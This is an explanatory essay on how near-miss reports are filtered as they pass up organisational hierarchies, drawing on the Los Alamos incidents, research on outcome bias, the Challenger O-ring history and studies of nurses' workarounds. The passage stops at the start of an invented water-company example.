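# How organisational hierarchies filter information about near-misses

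## What a near-miss is and how news of one should reach the top

A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of chance, a last safeguard or a timely recovery. Organisations that do dangerous work collect reports of near-misses because each one can expose a weakness before anyone is hurt. Most witnesses are front-line workers, the people who do or directly watch the technical work, such as engineers, operators, controllers and nurses. The people with authority to replace equipment, rewrite a procedure or stop a project are usually several levels higher, so the news has to pass up the hierarchy to reach them.

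On 5 September 2018, a hoist's main rope failed while lifting a 48-foot, 7,000-pound steel support column at a construction site at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The column crashed into other steelwork but injured nobody. According to the US Department of Energy's *OES 2019-02* (2019), a bulletin on near-misses, the rope was synthetic because the job required a material that does not conduct electricity. Its outer sheath showed only minor wear, but the critical damage was hidden in the load-carrying core. Afterwards the organisation decided to replace its synthetic hoist ropes every year. A month after the Los Alamos failure, rigging gave way at a building site in Evanston, Illinois, and steel beams fell 30 feet, killing one worker and severely injuring another. The two failures may have had different causes, but much of the difference in their results was due to where people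 were standing.

Evanston was an accident, an event that causes harm. "Incident" is a wider term that covers both accidents and near-misses. A barrier is a safeguard that must fail before a hazard causes harm. It may be physical, like a rope with strength to spare, or administrative, like a rule that someone must inspect the rope. The administrative barrier at Los Alamos had a gap because inspectors could see the rope's sheath but not its core.

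A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a known path to an accident, whether or not anyone saw it as a close call. The Department of Energy's *Joint Accident Investigation Report* (2019) describes an example from the same laboratory that December. Four men were using a small loader to lift pipe flanges onto a welding table. They had slid a lifting attachment, made for a different machine, onto the loader's forks without the safety pins that lock it in place. All four noticed that the pins were missing. The first three lifts went well, but on the fourth, the 350-pound attachment and a 268-pound flange slid off and struck one of the men in the face, arms and upper body. The precursor was present in all three successful lifts, but it is hard to imagine anyone logging them as near-misses.

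### Luck, or a safeguard that held

Safety bodies disagree about what must have prevented the harm for an event to count as a near-miss. The Department of Energy has a strict test. Something unexpected must have physically happened, and no barrier may have prevented the injury, so the good result must be due mainly to chance. *Near Miss Reporting Systems*, a fact sheet from the US National Safety Council, likewise credits only "a fortunate break in the chain of events". Mississippi State University Extension's *Dawg Tracks Safety Talk* attributes to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, a definition in which a slight shift in time or position would have caused the damage. The falling column meets the department's test, but it would fail the other two if it damaged the steelwork it hit, because both also rule out damage to property.

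Medical writers often define a near-miss by the intervention that prevented harm. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* defines it as an incident in which only a timely safety intervention prevented harm. *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery* has a similar definition but requires only that the interception come before permanent injury, so an incident that made a patient suffer for a few days could still count. If a nurse spots the wrong drug and takes it away, these definitions treat the incident as a near-miss, while the Department of Energy's treats her as a barrier that worked. A Ugandan hospital survey, *Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting*, counts an incident as a near-miss whether chance or interception prevented the harm.

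Some definitions are wider still. NETL, a Department of Energy laboratory, includes hazards and abnormal conditions that have not yet had any effect, as well as minor accidents that could have been serious if the distance or timing had been slightly different. Even the department's bulletin includes examples that don't fit its own test. In one, a worker fell five feet into a concrete ditch, landed on his shoulder and his head with his hard hat still on, and went back to work with minor restrictions. He was hurt, though a barrier had probably prevented a worse injury. In another, a worker found a missing end cap on a 277-volt heating wire and barricaded the area. Nothing had physically happened beyond the discovery. MSHA, the US mine regulator, uses the term "close call accident" for a quarry crane collapse that two men escaped by running.

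The definition of a near-miss determines which events managers hear about. A strict definition keeps the number of reports small, but it leaves out events in which four barriers failed and the fifth held, and managers may learn the most from those. A loose one produces more reports than people can handle. *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a study of hospital staff, quotes a nurse who picked up the wrong bag of intravenous fluid, noticed, and put it back. When told that this was a near-miss and needed a report, the nurse objected that "we would drown in paperwork". According to another account in the study, when a physician wrote orders in the wrong patient's chart, nurses did not consider it a near-miss if they had a chance to get the order corrected. A workable compromise is to count events where luck, a last safeguard or a recovery prevented harm, but only if serious harm was in prospect.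 Somebody still has to judge whether it was.

It also helps to record which of these averted the harm. One scheme reviewed in the primary-care classification separates "no harm, impact prevented" from "no harm, impact not prevented". A manager learns from the first that a safeguard works and from the second that there may not be one.

### The path of a report

For a near-miss to change anything, the news has to get through six steps, and it can fail at any of them.

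| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone on the front line sees that an event came close to serious harm. | The damage is out of sight, or the work ends well and nobody looks twice. |
| Interpreting | The witness works out what the event reveals about the risk. | People take the good result as proof that the safeguards are sound. |
| Reporting | The witness tells a supervisor or files a report. | The witness fixes the problem and keeps quiet, out of fear, haste or doubt that anyone will act. |
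| Summarising | Each level condenses what it receives and passes it up. | Detail and uncertainty drop out until the message sounds routine. |
| Deciding | Someone with authority changes the work or knowingly accepts the risk. | The message arrives too late, or loses to schedule and cost. |
| Answering | The reporter learns what came of the report. | The reporter hears nothing and does not bother next time. |

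At the US nuclear laboratories, much of this is compulsory. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 232.2A* (2017) requires sites to sort each abnormal event into a category within a set time, then report, investigate and analyse it. Under Berkeley Lab's procedure, the duty extends to subcontractors at any tier. For reports at the informational level, the department's representative must hear of the event by the close of the next business day, according to Department of Energy training slides (2018). The report then enters a database open to authorised users across the department's sites. The broken rope incident went through most of these steps. Investigators found the hidden damage, the organisation changed its replacement rule, and a bulletin shared the lesson with other sites.

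News of the missing pins never got that far. The crew worked for a subcontractor, Cross Connection, and the company that ran the laboratory had a technical representative whose job included giving written notice of any breach of Cross Connection's contract. The Department of Energy board found that people had seen the lifting attachment on the wrong machine before the accident, but nobody had documented it as a breach. Cross Connection's safety specialist walked the site daily with a checklist. He was supposed to keep these records and send them on, but he wiped the checklist clean at the end of each day.

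### Why there are levels at all

If every witness wrote directly to the director, a large organisation's director would have too much to read. Los Alamos employs more than 10,000 people. If each wrote one page a month about something that worried them, the director would have 10,000 pages to read. If instead there were a supervisor for every ten people, a manager for every ten supervisors and a division head for every ten managers, and each of them condensed ten pages into one, nobody would read more than ten pages a month, including the director. But the director's ten pages would then have to summarise 10,000. Levels also leave most decisions with people who know the work, and they make it clear who is responsible for each decision.

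Hierarchies rely on escalation, which means passing a concern to someone with more authority so that they can make or change a decision. They also rely on management by exception, in which senior people leave routine matters to those below and step in only when something departs from the plan or crosses a set limit. This is sensible, but a near-miss often doesn't count as an exception on the usual measures, because nobody is hurt and the schedule holds. The Department of Energy avoids this problem by requiring its sites to report near-misses as management concerns even though nobody was injured.

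Management by exception also depends on an earlier judgement about where exceptions are likely. Three tiers oversaw the work in the December accident: Cross Connection, the laboratory's operating contractor, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency above both. The upper tiers each relied on the one below to raise the alarm, but people in all three regarded the fenced yard where the men were working as low-risk and concentrated on the basement and the cooling towers. The operating contractor had scaled back its own checks because the subcontractor employed a full-time safety specialist, but the specialist had never watched a flange lift. The board conceded that better oversight might not have changed the events of that afternoon.

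### Counting injuries and counting warnings

A lagging indicator counts harm already done, such as injuries or crashes, so the falling column adds nothing to it. A leading indicator measures the state of safeguards before harm occurs, for instance the number of hoist ropes past their replacement date. The Department of Energy treats near-miss reports as a leading indicator, but their number is harder to interpret than a count of overdue ropes, because more reports may mean more danger or more candour. The department warns that an absence of reports can indicate a weak safety culture, so a manager who tries to reduce the number may succeed by discouraging people from reporting.

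The hope of forecasting rare disasters from frequent small events goes back to Herbert W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. He also pictured an accident as the end of a row of falling dominoes. EZ-PDH's *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis Help* explains that removing one domino, or putting a barrier between two of them, stops the sequence. Together, the two ideas gave employers a reason to care about accidents that injured no one.

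Heinrich's ratio has held up less well, partly because it depends on what one counts. *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites an estimate of about 7,700 near-misses for every serious medical accident, some 25 times Heinrich's figure for accidents without injury. That number is second-hand and comes from a different industry, but the definitions above are loose enough that a gap of this size is unsurprising. A more serious objection is that the ratio combines hazards with little in common. A building site could halve its cut fingers and sprained ankles while every synthetic rope on it decayed from the inside, and the ratio would lead its managers to expect fewer deaths.

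The causes of an accident have often led to milder incidents beforehand. In July 2018, on the same project as the December accident, a piece of angle iron weighing over 100 pounds fell about five feet onto a worker's hard hat. He needed hospital treatment and was cleared to return to work the following Monday. Cross Connection briefed its staff on spotting hazards and told them to keep clear of loads during lifts. The investigators found that five months later, workers in the yard were standing under a load during a lift.

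### Warnings that nobody puts together

Unlike Heinrich, the British sociologist Barry Turner asked why organisations that already have warnings fail to act on them. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared public inquiries into three disasters. In all three, he found rigid beliefs inside the institutions, decoy problems that drew attention away from the real one, and officials who brushed aside complaints from outsiders. His book *Man-Made Disasters* followed in 1978. Bills, Costello and Cattani (2023), in *Barry Turner*, rank it with Charles Perrow's better-known *Normal Accidents* (1984) as a founding work. *Disaster Incubation*, an essay on Turner's book, quotes its central question: "What stops people from acquiring and using appropriate advance warning information".

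Turner argued that disasters incubate over months or years, as events accumulate that contradict what people in the organisation believe about its hazards, but nobody puts those events together. People miss some of them and find harmless explanations for others. Still others become routine, a process related to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan later named the normalisation of deviance.

In a chapter for Kunreuther's *Risk* (1982), a collection of seminar papers, Turner described an organisation as a hierarchy of overlapping groups, each held together by shared assumptions. Each group gathers information about its own part of the world, uses some of it and, if it has enough power or persuasiveness, passes some of that on to others. An organisation can therefore have all the information that makes up a warning without any single group having enough to recognise it. Its beliefs are then corrected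 in jolts, which are harder the further those beliefs have drifted from reality. Turner added that errors spread through an organisation's ordinary rules, so a mistaken instruction travels down the same channels as a sound one and carries the same authority.

Turner's example was the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in England, where an explosion in 1974 killed 28 people. The official inquiry described the company as safety conscious and cleared its staff of knowingly taking a hazardous course to resume production. Yet the site held more than 360,000 gallons of flammable liquids under a licence for 8,500, and the company had carried out a major repair with limited design work, inspection and testing. As far as Turner could tell, hardly anyone there had imagined the hazard, so he thought it misleading to say that Nypro had responded badly to it.

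This evidence has a weakness, which Turner partly acknowledged. An inquiry works backwards from the disaster, so the warnings stand out in a way they did not at the time. He noted that such accounts tend to divide the past too neatly into safe routine and fatal error, and that the world is messier than the models, including his own. Researchers also cannot tell from a set of disasters how many other firms had the same kind of scattered warnings that nobody put together, yet came to no harm. To find out, they have to study organisations where the disaster did not happen, including the so-called high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer accidents than expected.

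## How a near-miss comes to be counted as a success

Experiments offer another way to avoid hindsight, because the experimenter can keep a decision the same and change only its outcome. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and escaped failure by chance in the third.

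Participants rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one, and rated the manager who failed significantly differently from both. If they had judged only the decisions, all three managers would have earned the same rating. If they had judged the results but allowed for luck, the near-miss manager might have landed somewhere in the middle. This is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Both students and people who worked on real space missions showed it. A manager who gets a good rating after a lucky escape has little reason to do anything differently, and the organisation has little reason to ask for a change.

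In a second set of experiments, the participants took the risks themselves. They ran a rover day by day in a computer simulation and could look up estimates of the damage to its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley showed them all data on past failures, then gave some of them a paragraph about near-misses. Those who read about the near-misses were more likely than the others to choose the riskier course.

Dillon and Tinsley's participants felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less probable. A machine that keeps surviving may really be safer than its operators feared, in which case they should lower their estimate of the danger. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that it did not account for their participants' response. They speculated that the feeling comes from association and the probability estimate from applying rules.

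A near-miss can also be evidence of greater danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer thinks a seal is equally likely to be sound or marginal. A sound seal fails on one flight in 1,000 and a marginal one on one flight in ten, so she puts the risk of failure on the next flight at about 5%. The flight comes back safely. If she learns nothing else, the chance that the seal is marginal drops from 50% to about 47%, and the risk for the next flight falls to 4.8%. But suppose she then takes the joint apart and finds burns. Flights come back with burns half the time when the seal is marginal but only one time in 20 when it is sound, so the chance that the seal is marginal rises to 91%, and the risk for the next flight to about 9%. If her manager records only a successful flight, he will lower his estimate of the risk when he should nearly double it.

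### Disasters that almost happened

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the response to a near-miss depends on how people interpret it. The researchers call a near-miss resilient when people see a disaster that did not happen, because the system seems to have withstood the hazard, and vulnerable when people see a disaster that almost happened. People who see a resilient near-miss underestimate the danger next time and take more risk, while those who see a vulnerable one take more precautions. This pattern appeared among people with differing expertise, in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise and running an oil rig with a dangerous storm on the way.

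People can often read the same near-miss as either a success or a warning. PreventionWeb gives the example of a house that survives a mudslide because of where some trees happened to grow. The owner can conclude that mudslides are no great threat to the house, or that the mudslide would have destroyed it if the trees had grown somewhere else.

Tinsley and her colleagues studied only good outcomes that depended on chance and excluded last-minute rescues, so their results may not apply to a nurse who catches a wrong drug at the bedside. Her check is a real safeguard, though how reassuring it is depends on whether she would catch such an error again.

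Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) examined how people prepare for storms and floods. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), both risk experts and members of the public became less protective after a near-miss.

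In a later pair of experiments, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told one group about an earlier hurricane that had done no harm, told a second about a near-miss that included some conspicuous bad news, and told a third nothing. The first group was the least likely to take protective measures. Its members had become more optimistic, which accounted for their choices, but their taste for risk had not increased. A bulletin that reports a close call and stresses that nobody was hurt could therefore leave its readers less careful than if they had never seen it. Mentioning what nearly happened, and what damage there was, might prevent that.

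Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, attributes the problem to neglect of base rates, or how often such things go wrong in general. Across four studies, he tested the idea that people who think about an event in concrete detail rely more on the particular case. If he is right, a vivid account of how one crew escaped harm could lead people to overlook the record of crews who did not.

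### When organisations recognise a near-miss

The evidence so far comes from people reading short scenarios, mostly alone. Engineers in a real organisation can consult colleagues and records, and they have years to change their minds. Dillon, Tinsley, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University and Edward Rogers of NASA therefore studied a database of anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. Their paper, *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, examines when observers recognise near-misses as such. The main result, as reported in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), was that recognition rose when NASA's leaders emphasised the significance of a project, and when they emphasised safety relative to other goals such as efficiency.

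Madsen said that talk alone would not be enough, because employees are good at picking up what their managers really value. The finding is encouraging because it suggests that outcome bias can change. In the mission records, however, it is only a correlation. Periods when leaders stressed safety may also have differed in budget, staffing or how recently an accident had occurred, and any of these could lead engineers to record more anomalies. The records also omit near-misses that nobody recognised or reported, so researchers have to infer them from existing reports.

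Tinsley has since written that organisations sometimes ignore near-misses because of poor leadership, but that more basic psychology also plays a part. Organisations can make its effects worse by writing down the conclusions it leads people to. According to Georgetown University's description of research on airlines by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, success leads decision-makers to turn their current practices into routines and to look less hard for improvements. Once a favourable reading of a near-miss is part of a routine, it can guide later decisions even if nobody feels optimistic.

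### Challenger's O-rings

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the boosters, which a contractor, Morton Thiokol, built. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission to investigate, and its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the trouble with the joint to almost nine years before the accident.

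Each booster was a stack of steel cases packed with fuel. Where two cases met, the rim of one fitted into a slot in the other, and two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches thick, sealed the gap. The second ring was a backup for the first. Putty filled the space on the side facing the fuel. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, so under the original design any burn on them meant that something had gone wrong.

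The first bad news came from a ground test in 1977, when Thiokol filled a case with water at high pressure to imitate a firing motor. Engineers had calculated that the joint would close up, but the metal on either side bent apart by up to 0.052 inches, which loosened the O-rings just when they needed to be tight. Thiokol reported the result to Marshall but did not think it mattered much. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed, and wrote that October that leaving the design alone was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, and the first, in January 1978, warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. When Ray visited an O-ring manufacturer, its staff told him that NASA was asking the ring to do more than it was meant to do.

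NASA nevertheless certified the joint in 1980 and listed it as having a backup. The same list contained a note that nobody could verify that the backup would work once pressure in the motor passed about 40% of its maximum.

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. This was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary O-ring in a joint between case segments on a recovered booster. Thiokol suspected that small holes in the putty had focused a jet of gas onto the ring. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight.

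In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work and took the joint off the list of parts with a backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so the shuttle programme needed a waiver. Michael Weeks signed it at headquarters in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. He later said that people in the programme had regarded the booster as "one of the least worrisome things". Several managers still believed that the second ring would hold unless the parts fitted together unusually badly. Some documents at both Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as having a backup long after the change.

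The tenth flight, in February 1984, returned with two eroded rings. Thiokol had already calculated that a gas jet through the putty could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in the laboratory a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed against 3,000 pounds per square inch. Marshall's problem report therefore concluded that the erosion was no obstacle to future launches. At the top-level review in March, NASA accepted the possibility of more erosion.

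Before the decision, an eroded ring meant that the joint was not working as designed. Afterwards, erosion shallower than 0.090 inches was treated as confirming the calculation, so a flight that returned with moderately eroded rings could count as evidence that the joint was sound. The difference between 0.090 and 0.095 inches became the safety margin, but it described how much damage a ring could take after it had sealed and did not show that the ring would seal.

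Meanwhile, a safety check was making the damage more common. Before each launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see if they leaked. At low pressure the putty could hide a leak, so NASA raised the pressure. But the stronger blast blew holes in the putty, and the holes let in the jets of gas. On the first nine flights, inspectors found one damaged ring in the joints between cases. After NASA raised the pressure there to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of flights had some damage. In the joints at the nozzles, where NASA raised the pressure in stages, the proportion of flights affected rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall knew about the connection, but they kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure that the rings had passed the test.

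In January 1985, a space shuttle launched after a cold spell with its booster joints at 53°F. Gas leaked past the first O-ring in a joint between booster cases, and for the first time the second O-ring showed signs of heat. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, remembered that the grease between the rings had turned black as coal. Thiokol told NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center that cold made such leaks more likely and that the same thing could happen on the next flight, but it described the condition as "not desirable" but "acceptable".

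An inspection that June found more erosion than the calculation allowed. On a flight in April, the first ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090, and had never sealed. The second ring had eroded too, but it had held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the limit applied only to a ring that had sealed. He said that the low-pressure leak check must have missed the fault, and that NASA was now using the higher pressure. His explanation may well have been correct, but it also kept the old limit in use for the joints between cases. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for one kind of joint, he should have suspected it for the other.

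This is what Vaughan meant by the normalisation of deviance. Literary Hub quotes her description of a "gradual process through which unacceptable practice or standards become acceptable", as people repeat the practice and no catastrophe follows. At every stage, someone had looked at the damage and produced a technical reason why the shuttle could fly. That reasoning came to rest partly on the previous flight's survival, and each new flight added experience that could support the next argument. In his own estimates of the shuttle's risk, Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, took up the statistical question of how much reassurance a run of safe flights can give.

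### What reached the top

NASA approved each launch through reviews at four levels. Contractors certified their own hardware at Level IV. Project managers such as Mulloy reviewed it at Level III, the shuttle programme manager in Houston at Level II, and the associate administrator for space flight at Level I.

The warning about cold from the January flight was lost as it moved up the hierarchy. On 8 February 1985, Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed analysis yet of the damage, including the effect of low temperature. Nobody mentioned the cold at the Level I review 13 days later. The only reference to the damage described erosion and leakage as acceptable because the rings were exposed only briefly and had a backup, although that backup had been off the official list for more than two years.

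After the June inspection, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, which required managers to address the problem before every flight. He waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last mission. According to the Rogers Commission, neither Jesse Moore at Level I nor Arnold Aldrich at Level II knew about the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone. The Commission went through several inches of paper from Challenger's readiness reviews and found no mention of the O-rings.

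Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and reporting levels keep knowledge from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. Each review was meant to settle problems so that the next could deal with the rest. Once Level III regarded erosion as settled, it had no obvious reason to spend Level I's time on the issue.

### The eve of the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. Their laboratory tests the previous year had given them reason to worry. The engineers had squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as happens in a real joint, where the ring had only a fraction of a second to restore contact. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered when they stopped the test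 after ten minutes.

Thiokol explained its concerns to Marshall in a first call at 5:45 that evening. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle projects, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed looking into. He later confirmed to the Commission that he had made the decision not to take the matter to Level II.

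A longer call began at about 8:45, and Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F. That limit came from the flight of the previous January, the coldest so far and the one with the blackened grease, so even the people trying to stop the launch had based their limit on a near-miss. Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying within the range of past experience. He objected to this launch because it would fall outside that range.

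George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation. As Vice recounts, Boisjoly felt that the usual burden of proof had been reversed, so that the engineers now had to show beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. During the break, one of them told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then recommended launching. The Rogers Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. The joint that failed was at about 31°F in the morning.

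### Two explanations of the same decision

The Commission concluded that the decision to launch was flawed and that those who made it were unaware of the recent history of the O-rings, of Thiokol's first recommendation against launching, and of its engineers' continued opposition after their managers had changed sides. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, sums up the charge that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed either to tell senior officials or to act promptly themselves.

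Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). She expected to find that managers had broken rules to keep to a schedule, but after years of studying documents and interviews, she decided that they had largely followed the rules. NASA's procedures routinely allowed waivers, as well as flights with known anomalies after an engineering review. During the teleconference, managers asked for the kind of quantitative case that such reviews always required, and the engineers could not fully supply one. Gas had also got past rings on a flight the previous October, at 75°F, which made it harder to blame the cold. In her view, the danger had become part of what the rules allowed, so people could do everything expected of them and still launch.

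The two accounts overlap more than this contrast suggests. The Commission itself wrote that NASA and Thiokol had responded to each new finding by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable. The accounts differ on what managers believed and on what would have happened if the people at the top had heard more.

The evidence favours Vaughan's account of what managers believed. The Commission found, from testimony and letters written at the time, that managers at Mulloy's level thought there was ample margin to fly with eroded rings. People concealing a danger do not usually write to one another as though it were under control. The belief was not confined to managers. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned his vice-president that the joint could cause loss of life, and described flying "without fear of failure" as a position Thiokol had mistakenly accepted until then.

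The claim that people consistently followed the rules is harder to defend. NASA required launch constraints to go to Level II, and this one did not. The 1983 waiver bypassed the board that normally handled such requests, though members of that board signed it. Ray had called the design unacceptable before the shuttle first flew, so at least some people at Marshall clearly recognised the deviance but lost the argument.

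Charles Perrow, who wrote *Normal Accidents*, objected that Vaughan had attributed to culture what was really an exercise of power. In his view, the engineers did not share a belief that the launch was safe. They said it was not, and people with more authority and a schedule to keep overruled them. The conversation about hats is the best evidence for this. Vaughan did not deny the pressure to launch, but she thought it worked mainly through what everyone at NASA had come to regard as normal well before the call. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Commission's work later in 1986, disagreed with the Commission and blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractor more than poor communication.

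Whether better-informed leaders would have stopped the launch is partly guesswork. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told the Commission that he would have insisted on a new design if he had known about the missing backup in 1982, but he said this after seven people had died. How leaders responded when they did hear about the problem is a better guide. Level I heard about the erosion in March 1984 and approved the next flight. NASA's deputy administrator then asked for a review of the joints, but the final answer came only in August 1985, at a briefing at headquarters. The briefing described the lack of a good second seal as "most critical", but also concluded that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed their leak checks and met a few other conditions. Headquarters received the warning together with a judgement that the risk was acceptable, and nobody grounded the shuttle.

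The teleconference was different because the contractor had never before recommended against a launch over the O-rings. "Do not launch below 53°F" would have been much harder to classify as a known problem than another eroded ring. In this one case, the Commission was probably right that passing the message up would have changed the outcome.

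## How workarounds hide the difficulty of the work

Engineers could measure the burns when a shuttle booster came back with damaged O-rings. In much other work, the person who runs into a problem deals with it on the spot, leaving nothing to measure by the end of the shift.

*Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) describes a nurse on a cancer ward who ran out of clean linen during a night shift. She took some from another unit, with a few extra sets for her colleagues. This is first-order problem solving, which means getting whatever is missing and finishing the task. Her patients had clean beds, but the people who supplied the linen did not learn that they had sent too little, and the other unit was now short.

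Second-order problem solving means also acting on the cause, even if only by telling someone who could remove it. On another cancer ward, a two-year-old arrived from intensive care asleep on a specialised bed that should have stayed behind. When intensive care asked for the bed, the ward nurse returned it, then phoned the unit's manager so that the new nurse who had sent it would know next time. She began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

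### Nurses who fix the problem and move on

Tucker and Edmondson drew on 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, and interviewed 12 nurses afterwards. They counted 194 failures, of which 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medication for a whole shift. The other 166 were problems, in which something stopped a nurse from doing a task as planned, usually because supplies, equipment or information were missing or wrong. For 93% of the problems, the nurses did what they needed to continue working and told no one. They brought the other 7% to someone's attention, by the researchers' broad definition of doing so. The medication-safety institute ISMP reports in *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies* that Tucker's research found only one instance in which the system changed to make a problem less likely to recur.

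The 93% does not measure how many near-misses nurses keep to themselves, because some of the problems, such as a missing sheet, were not near-misses. But the problems also included missing medications and ordinary meals delivered to diabetic patients. A nurse who replaces the meal in time protects the patient but also removes the evidence of the mistake.

Tucker and Edmondson blamed this on three things that hospitals usually regard as strengths. Nurses learn to take personal responsibility for whatever goes wrong in front of them. Hospitals staff their wards efficiently, which leaves nurses no spare time to trace causes. And because nurses are supposed to run their units without constant supervision, there is often no manager nearby with the authority to raise problems with other departments, where many of them start. Bad nursing is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had chosen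 eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, and nine of the ten nurses they followed for an entire shift stayed late without pay, for 45 minutes on average.

Of the nurses interviewed, 70% believed their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions alone. One said that if she raised a small problem, her manager would tell her to solve it herself. The "make it work" practice in Washington's airport control tower reflected a similar expectation. Most of the nurses who discussed coping also said they felt gratified when they found a way round an obstacle.

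Reporting takes time too. The Harvard Gazette (2002) noted that the nurses' average task took two minutes, while documenting a problem could take seven. At the rate Tucker and Edmondson observed, a nurse met five to six problems in an eight-hour shift. Documenting them all at seven minutes each would add nearly 40 minutes to the 33 that nurses already lost to coping with failures. The most experienced nurses were especially good at getting past problems, according to the Harvard Gazette, so managers may see the fewest signs of trouble on wards with very skilled staff.

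### Work as imagined and work as done

David Woods, who studies how people handle complex technology, describes a "law of fluency", under which well-adapted work "occurs with a facility that belies the difficulty of the demands resolved" (quoted in Surfing Complexity's *The hard parts about making it look easy*, 2020). People who know the field can recognise the difficulty when they watch an expert work, but senior managers often don't know the field, and most of them don't watch the work being done.

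Managers rely on what ergonomists call work as imagined, which Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, in *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, define as people's ideas about how others do or should do their work. Work as done is what the people doing the job experience. A passage by Steven Shorrock in Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019) traces the observation behind the distinction to the 1950s. Neither version is automatically right, since a written procedure may contain a precaution whose purpose the staff have forgotten. Anyone who wants to plan or improve work has to picture it first, as Hollnagel points out in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done*, but the picture becomes dangerous when nothing corrects it.

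Patterson and Wears (2015), in *Resilience and precarious success*, studied a hospital pharmacy that prepared chemotherapy and other high-risk drugs for children. Demand had risen sharply, but the pharmacy's resources had not. Psych Safety's summary of the study, also titled *Resilience and Precarious Success*, describes how one expert pharmacist kept up. He mixed stable drugs a day ahead and left the pharmacy door ajar so he could overhear which children on the ward were getting worse. None of this appeared in incident reports, because nothing had yet failed. Patterson and Wears concluded that the hospital's leaders misjudged how much effort the work took.

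The researchers observed one pharmacy for a day, so the study cannot show how common such misjudgements are. But it avoids the main weakness of Turner's disaster inquiries, because the researchers described the hidden strain before anything had gone wrong.

If the pharmacist's methods had failed, an investigation might well have missed the strain. Woods (2002) argues in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* that people's adaptations hide the complexity of their work from those who review it after a failure, and that the reviewers then blame human error. Someone reviewing a wrong dose would probably find that the pharmacist had departed from procedure, but might not find out how many doses had been on time because of his workarounds.

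### An invented project, seen from above

Suppose a water company is replacing the control systems at its treatment plants, one plant at a time. The company allows 12 weeks for the first plant, and the team finishes in 12 weeks, on budget and with no injuries.

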